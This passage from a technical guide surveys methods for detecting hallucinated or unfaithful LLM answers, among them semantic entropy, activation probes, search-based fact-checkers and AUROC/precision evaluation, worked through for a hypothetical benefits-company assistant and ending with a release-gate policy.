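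Asking a model for its confidence can catch errors where the stated confidence is low, but it misses false beliefs stated with high confidence, such as a 30-day wait for dental cover learned from other companies' plans. The benefits company can easily check whether stated confidence is useful by recording it for all 400 test answers. If it is the same for the 16 unfaithful answers as for the rest, it won't help identify errors.

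### Comparing repeated answers

A model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, while details it invents tend to change from one attempt to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this to detect hallucinations from the model's text alone. It generates several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree with each sentence of the original. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to compare them: similarity of wording and meaning, questions about the sentence, counts of word sequences, an entailment model, or a prompt to a language model. The prompt worked best, but it takes a lot of computation. The original test of SelfCheckGPT covered only 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

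The extra answers must be able to differ, so if the benefits assistant is set to always select the most probable token, the company would have to turn on random sampling to generate them.

### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, therefore measures how widely the answers spread across meanings. The procedure has three steps:

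1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, as judged by an entailment model or a language model.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The formula is:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

The sum runs over the meaning groups, and *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. If token probabilities are available, *p*(*c*) comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. Otherwise it is the group's share of the answers, which worked about as well. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

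Suppose an employee asks how long the wait for dental cover is, and the company samples ten answers. The manual gives 90 days.

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of "90 days" | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Seven of "90 days", two of "30 days", one of "60 days" | 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 0.80 nats |
| Ten different waits | ln 10 | 2.30 nats |
| Ten of "30 days" | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |

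The first and last rows both score 0, although the answers are all right in one and all wrong in the other, and more sampling won't change that. The second row shows another limit. The method gives one score per question, not one per answer, so an employee who receives "90 days" gets the same warning as one who receives "30 days".

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, scored 0.691, so the grouping accounts for much of the benefit. Farquhar and colleagues asked the questions closed-book, because the models made too few errors to study when given the source passages. The result may therefore not carry over to an assistant that answers from a manual.

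Grouping also causes some false alarms. One model, asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The benefits assistant could trigger the same mistake if it sometimes answered "90 days" and sometimes only "about three months".

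Semantic entropy's weakness on consistent errors is large when people commonly make the same errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, it scored 0.58, barely better than guessing. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, but not enough to tell them apart.

Rewording the question may expose some errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur whatever the wording. It calls the recurring errors "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues use for arbitrary errors. The company could reword the question for a few of its ten samples at no extra cost, for example as "How soon can I see a dentist on the plan?", but the score will still be 0 if the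 model answers 30 days to every version.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Drawing ten samples for each of the assistant's 2,000 daily answers would mean generating 20,000 extra answers a day. Each comparison between two samples checks entailment in both directions, so grouping ten samples takes 18 checks (nine comparisons) if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

Those figures apply to short answers with one claim. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that would be answered by each claim, and sampled three new answers to each question. With one question per claim, checking a typical benefits answer with five claims would require 15 new answers, plus model calls to split the text and write the questions.

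### Token probabilities

A detector can also use the token probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty, without generating more text. Suppose the assistant writes that the insurer's phone line closes at 8 p.m., and that "8" had a probability of 55% while "5" had 40%. The probabilities show that the choice was close, which a reader couldn't tell from the text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that this kind of signal separates right from wrong answers substantially better than the confidence a model states.

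Simple methods average the probabilities over the whole answer, which can hide one doubtful number among dozens of easy words. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treat the probabilities as a time series. For each token, their detector takes the log probabilities of the chosen token and its 19 leading alternatives. It adds five summary figures, including how evenly the probability is spread among the alternatives and how sharply the model's certainty changed from the previous token. A small neural network with five million parameters processes the sequence in both directions. It then averages its output over the 15% of positions with the strongest signals and converts the result into a probability of hallucination.

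The order of the numbers matters a lot. On a collection of factual and reasoning errors, the best classifier that used only whole-answer averages had an F1 score of 0.43, while HALT had 0.67. HALT could have learned only that longer answers contain more errors, so Shapiro and colleagues tested length alone. Length had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

HALT needs no extra calls if the system already returns the 20 probabilities, but it does need training for each model, and Shapiro and colleagues used about 60,000 labelled answers. It processes only the probabilities, not the words or the source, so it can detect uncertainty in the middle of a calculation, where the text may look normal. For the same reason, it has no direct way to detect a confident claim that contradicts the manual. If "8" had a probability of 99%, HALT would find little uncertainty. Low probability can also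 come from a harmless choice between synonyms.

Another method measures how hard it is to divert a model from its answer. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) generate an answer normally, then a second one while blocking any token that leads back to the first answer's meaning. When the question was the capital of France, the most probable tokens kept leading back to Paris, even through the spelling "Par-ee". When the question was the last US state to allow alcohol again after Prohibition, the model switched from Mississippi to Utah after only two blocked attempts. A classifier trained on trivia questions computes a score from the number of blocked tokens, their probabilities and a few other features.

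This method takes one extra answer instead of ten, though each blocked token adds some work. It suits questions with one short answer. A model is as hard to divert from a strongly held false belief as from a true one.

### Probes on the model's own activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations, in this case whether the text is hallucinated. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known recent example, which flags invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing.

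They first had models write long, detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation, and labelled it as supported or not. Items without enough evidence counted as hallucinated. The probe learned to predict these labels with a simple formula:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations for one token at a late layer of the model, **w** and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has to compute **h** anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in a single token, such as the last digits of a year.

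On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A variant that also trains small additions to the model reached 0.90, but these additions can change what the model writes. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine items, the plain probe caught 65% of the invented ones and the variant caught 72%. At that threshold, an answer with 20 genuine names and dates would have two false flags on average, and Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production.

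They also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold and replacing the answer with an abstention. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Some of the errors may come from the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A probe trained on such labels will learn some of their mistakes, and a test that uses such labels can't measure the probe's accuracy exactly.

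A larger limitation is that the probe focuses on names and dates, so it may miss false links between genuine details. If the assistant writes that the dental plan pays 50% of the cost of fillings, "50%" and "fillings" are both in the manual, and only the link between them is wrong. The probe was also trained on facts about the world, not on agreement with a supplied document. It did detect wrong answers in mathematics, which it was never trained on, so it may detect more than invented names. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and reports better detection of individual tokens.

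Unlike repeated sampling, probes can catch some errors that a model makes consistently. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the misconceptions where semantic entropy scored 0.58. A probe learns from examples labelled right and wrong, so it can work even when the model's answers don't vary, but those examples need to resemble the errors it is used to detect. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on activations did worse on questions from a different collection than its training data.

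### Reading the answer with a second model

A company whose model runs on someone else's servers can't use probes on that model's activations. It can instead feed the source, the question and the finished answer to a small open-weight model and run a classifier on the small model's activations. This works whichever model wrote the answer.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (May 2026), Singh, Paudel and Roy tested this using seven different models as the second model, which they call the analyzer. They computed 18 kinds of signal and trained classifiers on 72,135 labelled examples from five collections. The most useful signal was how much attention each part of the analyzer gave to the source while processing the answer. In one classifier, this signal and the spread of the attention together accounted for more than 88% of the total weight.

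The analyzers had from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, but their best scores on RAGTruth, the hand-labelled collection of source-based answers, ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters slightly outscored one with 8 billion. A company could therefore use a small, fast analyzer and lose little accuracy, at least on answers like these.

The results were weaker on a collection that the classifiers had not trained on, where the analyzers' balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for the small MiniCheck entailment model. Singh and colleagues blame the length of the sources, which averaged about 3,000 characters, whereas the sources used in training were cut to 1,200. Ten 100-word passages from the benefits manual would total about 6,000 characters, so the company would have to retrain the classifiers on longer sources.

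Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) use a simpler method in *Grounding Probes*. They average the second model's middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens and apply a linear classifier to the result. Trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers, the classifier scored between 0.879 and 0.894 with four different second models and took between 60 and 198 milliseconds per answer.

They also asked the same second models directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. The models' probability of "yes" scored only 0.418 to 0.728, so their activations evidently held information about support that their replies did not reflect. This is a reason to distrust a quick yes-or-no check by a small model, though it doesn't show that a large judge with a detailed prompt would do as badly.

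The method has two limits that matter for a benefits assistant. It accepts at most 4,096 tokens and cuts longer inputs from the end, where the answer is. Ten short passages fit, but if the input included a whole chapter of the manual, the answer would be cut off. Its accuracy at a fixed threshold was much lower for the two models in RAGTruth that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers. The benefits assistant's hallucination rate is lower still, at 4% on the test set and 3% in live use.

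### Measuring the distance from the source

A company that runs its own open-weight model can compare the answer with the source more directly. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, average the writing model's activations over the answer to get one list of numbers, **a**. A separate small model converts the fetched passages into another list, and a simple formula fitted on 200 examples makes this list, **d**, comparable with the first. The detector then measures the distance between them:

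*D* = √((**a** − **d**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**a** − **d**))

The matrix **Σ** describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. After dividing by it, a small shift in a direction that usually varies little can count for more than a large shift in one that varies a lot. The detector flags the answer if *D* is above a threshold set on the same 200 examples.

On medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.942 and added less than a thousandth of a second. GPT-4o as a judge scored 0.948 but took about 5.3 seconds per answer. SelfCheckGPT with ten samples scored 0.871 and took about 28.5 seconds.

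However, the test cases were easier than live errors. The researchers created the hallucinated half by swapping the source for one that contradicted the answer. In a harder test, they also used sources that covered the topic but only partly supported the answer. With a Qwen model on the medical questions, the score for separating faithful answers from contradicted ones was 0.99, but it fell to 0.92 for partly supported ones. On questions that combine several facts, the score for partial support was 0.84. The claim about adult braces is a partial-support error, because the manual contains plenty about dental cover but nothing about braces for adults.

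Like any faithfulness check, these source-based detectors miss errors in the source itself, so they would probably pass an answer that copies the insurer's outdated closing time from the manual.

### Checking claims against search results

Only outside evidence can show that the manual is out of date. Many search-based checkers follow the design of SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE splits an answer into self-contained claims and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs five Google searches by default, and a language model judges whether the results support the claim.

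SAFE is thorough but slow. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that checking one long biography took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 when the steps ran one after another. Their checker, BAFE, took about seven minutes and cost $0.07. It tries a Wikipedia page first and runs a single web search only if the page doesn't support the claim. On 786 claims that people had checked with full internet access, BAFE agreed with the human verdicts 89.3% of the time and SAFE 84.5%. They also found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or distracting material.

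Other successors reduce the work in different ways. *DeepFact* (2026) describes FIRE as a loop in which the model either gives a verdict or writes another query, stopping once it is confident. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore checks only verifiable claims, VeriFastScore extracts and judges all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact skips the search for claims on which the model is already confident. Skipping searches saves money but brings back the old weakness, because the model may be confident in a false claim and never search for evidence.

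In *FIRE* (2024), checking 559 claims with GPT-4o-mini cost $3.36 and took 4.25 hours with SAFE, compared with $0.34 and 1.25 hours with FIRE. At those rates, checking the assistant's 10,000 daily claims would cost about $60 a day with SAFE and $6 with FIRE. Speed is the bigger problem in a chat, because checking a five-claim answer one claim at a time would take more than two minutes with SAFE and about 40 seconds with FIRE.

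A search can also return nothing useful. The benefits manual is private, so no web page will confirm that dental cover starts after 90 days. BAFE counts a claim as an error if both of its checks fail to support it, so it would reject correct claims about the plan. *OpenFC* (2026) is safer because it has separate verdicts for too little evidence and for credible sources that disagree. The company should search the manual for claims about the plan and use the web only for outside facts, such as the insurer's phone hours.

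A fact-checker can answer "not enough information" even when its search has found the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a checker built on a model with nine billion parameters. When the checker searched small collections of relevant passages, it gave this verdict on 34 claims that the evidence settled. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and on the other 18 it gave a firm verdict that the checker's validation rules overturned.

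One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the validation rules changed the verdict to "not enough information", an error that more searching would not have fixed.

When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with full ones, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss. Results from a small, tidy set of evidence are therefore a poor predictor of how well a checker will perform when it searches the open web.

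The search may also return the same mistake the assistant made. If several online directories list an old closing time, the checker may treat them as confirmation. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with a search tool often answer from the short extracts without opening the pages, so a misleading extract can go straight into the answer. Deliberate deception does more damage. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognized 96% of false claims when given no evidence, 94% when given simple fabricated evidence, and 59% after two rounds of a strategy designed to make the evidence more persuasive.

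### Is reliable detection possible at all?

Every family of detectors misses some errors, and a theoretical result suggests that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) treat the truth as an unknown set of statements, *K*, which is one of a known list of possible sets. The model's possible outputs form another set, *G*, and the model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. The detector receives statements from *K* one at a time and can check whether any given statement is in *G*. After each step, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onward.

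Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is exactly as hard as working out which set on the list is *K*. Learning theorists have known for decades that, for most lists, true examples alone are not enough to identify *K*.

A simple case shows why. Suppose an insurer accepts claim codes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, either without end or up to some limit. The model will state that any whole number is an accepted code. The detector sees only accepted codes, in any order and with repeats, and the highest so far is 40. If the limit is 40, the model hallucinates. If there is no limit, it doesn't. Both fit everything the detector has seen. If it concludes that the limit is 40, code 41 may arrive next and prove it wrong, and the same can happen at 41, 42 and every later number. If it concludes that there is no limit, and the limit really is 40, no further example will ever correct it. (The paper's own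 illustration, in which *K* is the set of multiples of an unknown number, is actually a case where detection works, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually gives the number.)

The problem disappears if the detector also receives false statements marked as false. It can then assume that the model doesn't hallucinate until it receives a marked falsehood that the model would produce. In the example, "code 41 is not accepted" is enough to show that the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this strategy works for every list of possible sets, provided that every statement eventually appears with a correct label.

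The impossibility theorem concerns only a verdict on everything a model could ever output, not on one answer, and it requires that verdict to eventually become right in every possible case. A detector that catches 70% of errors doesn't meet this standard but may still be useful. Semantic entropy does better than guessing without any labelled errors, because it tries to detect only errors that vary when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The theorem's setting also has no prompts and no source document. When there is a source document, such as a manual, anyone can look up whether it supports a claim, which provides information that true examples alone cannot.

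The positive half of the result assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how wrong labels would affect it, and they set no bound on how many labelled errors a detector needs. The theorem supports probe builders' existing practice of training on both right and wrong answers. The benefits company has only 16 unfaithful answers in its test set, too few to both train and test a detector, so it would need to collect more from complaints, older versions of the assistant and reviews of live answers.

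## Measuring how good a detector is

A company that uses a detector on live answers must choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. Published evaluations mostly report AUROC, which summarizes a detector's performance over every possible threshold. A detector with a high AUROC may still raise mostly false alarms at the one threshold the company uses.

### From scores to a curve

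Suppose a detector scores seven answers, three of them unfaithful.

| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |

A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three unfaithful answers and wrongly flags one of the four faithful ones. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three but wrongly flags two faithful ones. Researchers usually call a detector's sensitivity its recall, and its false-alarm rate is 1 minus its specificity. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

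The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful answer. The unfaithful answer scores higher in nine of them, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The base rate doesn't affect it either, because each pair contains one answer of each kind. That makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how many flags will be right.

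### What happens when hallucinations are rare

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate of unfaithful answers. The benefits assistant gives 2,000 answers a day, of which 60 are unfaithful. The table compares two detectors that each catch 80% of the unfaithful ones.

| | 10% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers flagged | 48 | 48 |
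| Faithful answers flagged | 194 | 19 |
| Total flags | 242 | 67 |
| Precision | 20% | 71% |

In general, with recall *R*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *Rb* / (*Rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

AUROC barely reflects this difference. If each detector's curve is two straight lines meeting at the point in the table, the AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.895. But if the live check withheld every flagged answer, the detector with the lower AUROC would block 194 faithful answers a day and the other would block 19. Each would let 12 unfaithful answers through.

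Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a detector that never flags anything classifies 97% of the assistant's answers correctly. F1, which combines precision and recall, can be misleadingly high for a detector that flags everything. Such a detector has an F1 of 0.67 when half of the answers in a test are hallucinated.

### Labels that reward the wrong detectors

To calculate any of these figures, an evaluator has to know which answers are wrong. Many researchers have labelled answers automatically with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. They typically count an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

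Suppose the reference answer is "90 days". The correct reply "Your dental cover starts 90 days after your first day of work" has ten extra words and scores 0.29, so it counts as hallucinated. The wrong reply "30 days" matches one of the two words and scores 0.5, so it counts as correct.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such labels in *The Illusion of Progress*. They tested six detectors on closed-book answers from a Llama model and a Mistral model, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Perplexity, a measure based on average token probability, had the largest drop, with its AUROC falling from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of Mistral answers. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

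Not every detector did worse with the new labels. Semantic entropy's average fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral's answers but rose slightly on Llama's. The new labels were also imperfect. Three people checked 200 answers, deliberately including some where the two labelling methods disagreed. They confirmed 74% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's.

ROUGE-L favours detectors that respond to answer length. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. Janiak and colleagues lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating their sentences, without adding information, and the measured AUROC on one question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

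Answer length remained a good predictor even with the better labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The length of a single Mistral answer had an average AUROC of 0.693. Eigenscore, which compares a model's activations across repeated answers, scored 0.694, and perplexity scored 0.635. The average length of several answers to the same question scored 0.713, not far below semantic entropy's 0.732.

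Length would be a poor live check for the benefits assistant, since "Yes, the plan covers adult braces" is short and wrong. It is useful as a baseline, because a detector that can't beat a word count has not shown that it is worth running. Length is not always this informative, and it did much worse than HALT in HALT's own tests.

### Scores that run backwards

A detector can also rank answers in the wrong order. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones: semantic entropy, a model judge, and a checker that retrieves outside evidence.

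Cherif attributes the semantic entropy result to the small models repeating the same misconception when they were wrong but giving varied answers when they were right. The judge and the retrieval checker gave nearly the same score to every answer, so the direction of their ranking meant little. All the models in the study ran on one modest graphics processor, and the result may not apply to a large judge.

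Cherif reversed the scores of the three methods, which turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*. Semantic entropy then scored 0.527 and the judge 0.510, both close to guessing. The retrieval checker scored 0.454, so its original ranking of all 600 answers must have been slightly better than guessing, at 0.546, even though it did worse than guessing on some of the question sets. Reversing a score after looking at the test labels makes a detector look better than it would be in use. The company should use separate answers to decide whether to reverse a score.

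The questions came from three sets, on which the models hallucinated in 2.5%, 74% and 93% of their answers. The highest AUROC any method reached on a single set, 0.932, is based on only five hallucinated answers. On the set with the 93% rate, the six methods had an average F1 of 0.85 with thresholds tuned for that set, lower than the 0.96 that flagging every answer would have scored.

### Two newer benchmarks

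Studies of detectors usually differ in their models, prompts and labels, so a higher score may reflect those differences rather than a better detector. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed many of these differences. They ran 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets, which range from trivia and summaries to computer code. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and left out the abstentions.

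The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on answers to the tasks in RAGTruth, the dataset closest to the benefits assistant's work. PRISM and MIND are classifiers that take a model's activations as input, and both were trained on labelled answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
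| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PRISM | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MIND | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

PRISM was the best of 16 detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen3-8B it did worse than prompting the model to rate its own confidence. A detector chosen from results on one model could therefore be a poor choice for another. Performance also depends on the type of task. No detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries from any of the four models, while one classifier reached 0.93 on the tool-use tasks.

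Access to activations raised the best scores but not always the average. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that used only text averaged 0.661 across all the tasks, compared with 0.665 for those that used token probabilities and 0.659 for those that used activations.

No AUROC in the main results is below 0.50, although more than a dozen are between 0.50 and 0.51. Some detectors that weak should have scored just below 0.50 by chance. The results may therefore include reversed scores, which would hide the fault that Cherif found.

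*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors against human labels. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three models, and 35% of the answers are unfaithful. The sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. To find more errors, the researchers picked questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. People then labeled every sentence. Individual annotators were only about 77% accurate, so the researchers collected up to six opinions on each answer.

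Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge with one carefully written prompt, did best, with an F1 of 0.694. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, reached 0.675, and a Mistral model trained on labelled examples reached 0.663. The last two had an advantage because the researchers chose their thresholds using the same answers they were tested on. Adding three labelled examples to the judge's prompt made almost no difference.

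All the detectors did worse on long sources. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and the trained model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Ten passages from the benefits manual total about 6,000 characters, so results on short sources would probably overstate how well a detector would work for the assistant.

The judge caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, and 60% of its flags were right, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 29%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on the benefits assistant's answers, it would raise about 610 flags a day, and only 8% of them would be right. TRIVIA+ is difficult and the judge is an old model, so a current one should do better on ordinary benefits questions. Even so, precision measured where 35% of answers are unfaithful does not apply to a system where 3% are.

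Chen and colleagues also replaced the human test labels with flawed ones to measure the effect of label noise:

| Test labels | Measured F1 of the judge with three examples |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.692 |
| Labels from a model judge | 0.929 |
| Human labels with 15% flipped at random | 0.613 |

Random errors in the test labels made the detector look worse than it was. Labels from a similar judge made it look far better, because the two judges made many of the same mistakes. A company that tests a model judge against another judge's labels may therefore mostly be measuring how similar the two judges are. Noise in the training labels had a smaller effect, lowering the trained model's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

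### Why scores from different benchmarks don't compare

A detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector, as Belikova and Rykov argue in their 2026 review of the field. One reason is that benchmarks get their errors in different ways. Some contain mistakes that models made during normal tasks. Others contain mistakes that were provoked, for example by withholding the document a question depends on, or written deliberately.

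Deliberate errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. In HaluEval, a model wrote wrong answers on request. Chen and colleagues' trained Mistral detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, compared with 0.671 on natural errors in RAGTruth and 0.663 in TRIVIA+. The detector had probably learned to recognize how the invented answers were written.

Benchmarks also differ in whether they label a true but unsupported addition as a hallucination, so a detector that flags the addition would be right on some benchmarks and wrong on others.

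Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer matters just as much. Suppose a detector checks claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in 23% of faithful answers that contain five claims (1 − 0.95⁵). Comparing one detector's per-claim rate with another's per-answer rate would therefore be meaningless.

When a benchmark marks the exact words at fault, a detector's score also depends on how its marks are compared with the annotator's. In an example by Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations and metric work with characters, words, names or sentences.

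For example, the assistant writes "The insurer's phone line closes at 8 p.m.", and an annotator marks "8 p.m." as the error.

| Words the detector marks | Exact match | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 | Sentence-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| "8 p.m." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "closes at 8 p.m." | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which counts a mark as correct if it lies entirely inside the annotated words. They also show that a detector could get a perfect score by marking a single character in each annotated error, which would cover about 3% of the erroneous text. They recommend reporting the metric alongside a measure of overlap.

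Even people score badly on some of these measures. Belikova and Rykov took 154 answers that several people had marked and compared each person's marks with everything the others had marked. The average score was 0.07 for exact matches and 0.75 for Span Coverage F1.

### Testing a detector on the company's own answers

Because published scores transfer so poorly, the benefits company should run its own comparison before it pays for a detector.

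1. **Collect and label answers.** Take the faithful answers from a random sample of live traffic. That sample will contain few unfaithful ones, so add more from complaints and older versions of the assistant. People should label them all under the same written rules.
2. **Split them into a tuning set and a test set.** Keep all answers to the same question on one side, so that a trained detector can't benefit from having seen the question. Use only the tuning set to train a detector, check the direction of its scores and choose a threshold.
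3. **Score answer length.** Count the words in each answer and calculate the AUROC. If length alone reaches 0.70, a detector with 0.72 has added little.
4. **Run a plain model judge.** Give it the passages, the answer and the labelling rules. A judge that replies only yes or no has one recall and one false-alarm rate instead of a full curve, so AUROC is a poor way to compare it with a detector that gives graded scores. Set the other detector's threshold to match the judge's false-alarm rate on the tuning set, then compare their recall on the test set.
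5. **Choose a threshold from the number of false alarms the company can accept.** For a rate of 1%, sort the scores of 400 faithful tuning answers and put the threshold between the fourth and fifth highest.
6. **Measure recall and the false-alarm rate on the test set, then calculate precision at the live base rate of 3%.** Precision taken directly from the test set would be too high, because of the added unfaithful answers.
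7. **Calculate the margins of error.** If the detector catches 13 of 16 unfaithful answers, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 57% to 93%. With 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. The false-alarm rate needs even more care. Four false alarms in 400 faithful answers are compatible with a true rate of 0.4% to 2.5%. At 80% recall, live precision could then be anywhere from about 49% to 86%.
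8. **Look at the errors by type.** Compare results for short and long sources, for contradictions and unsupported additions, and for answers of similar length. A detector that does well overall but misses invented benefits such as adult braces may be catching only the less costly mistakes.

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model behind the assistant, even if the detector stays the same.

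## Setting a release gate

The benefits company should write down its release gate before it tests a new version, because a team that has spent weeks on a version can usually find a reason to excuse a poor score. The rule has to name the changes that trigger testing, the tests to run, the results that block release and the person who may overrule a block.

### The benefits assistant's gate

The company runs every test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the search step. An update by the model's supplier counts as a change of model even if the name stays the same. Small prompt changes also count, because adding one sentence greatly changed Claude 2.1's needle score. When the benefits office edits the manual, only the document store changes, so the company revises the correct answers to the affected questions and runs only those questions and the needle test.

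| Test | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|
| 400 general questions | More than 24 unfaithful answers (6%) |
| The same 400 questions, compared with the current version | Significantly more new failures than repairs |
| 300 further questions about money or health | More than 3 unfaithful answers (1%) |
| 60 needle trials | More than 2 missed needles |
| The 360 general questions that the manual answers | More than 18 abstentions (5%) |

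The company chose these limits itself. In live use, the current version gives unfaithful answers at about three-quarters of its test rate. If that ratio held, a version at the 6% limit would give about 90 unfaithful answers a day instead of 60, and the benefits office has to decide whether it can accept that increase.

The limit on errors about money and health is stricter because those errors do more harm. An employee who is given the wrong closing time for the phone line has to call again, but one who books a $1,200 crown during the waiting period because of a wrong answer pays the whole bill.

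For the needle trials, the company loads its test copies of the manual through the same software as the real one. A document cut in half would cause about five missed needles, so a limit of two is low enough to catch the problem.

The cap on abstentions stops a version from passing by declining questions. It covers only the 360 questions that can be answered from the manual, since declining is correct for the other 40.

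Only the head of the benefits office may overrule a block, and must do so in writing and set a deadline for fixing the fault. Nobody may overrule the limit for money and health. The company can return to the previous version without a test, so that it can withdraw a bad release quickly.

### What a passing score proves

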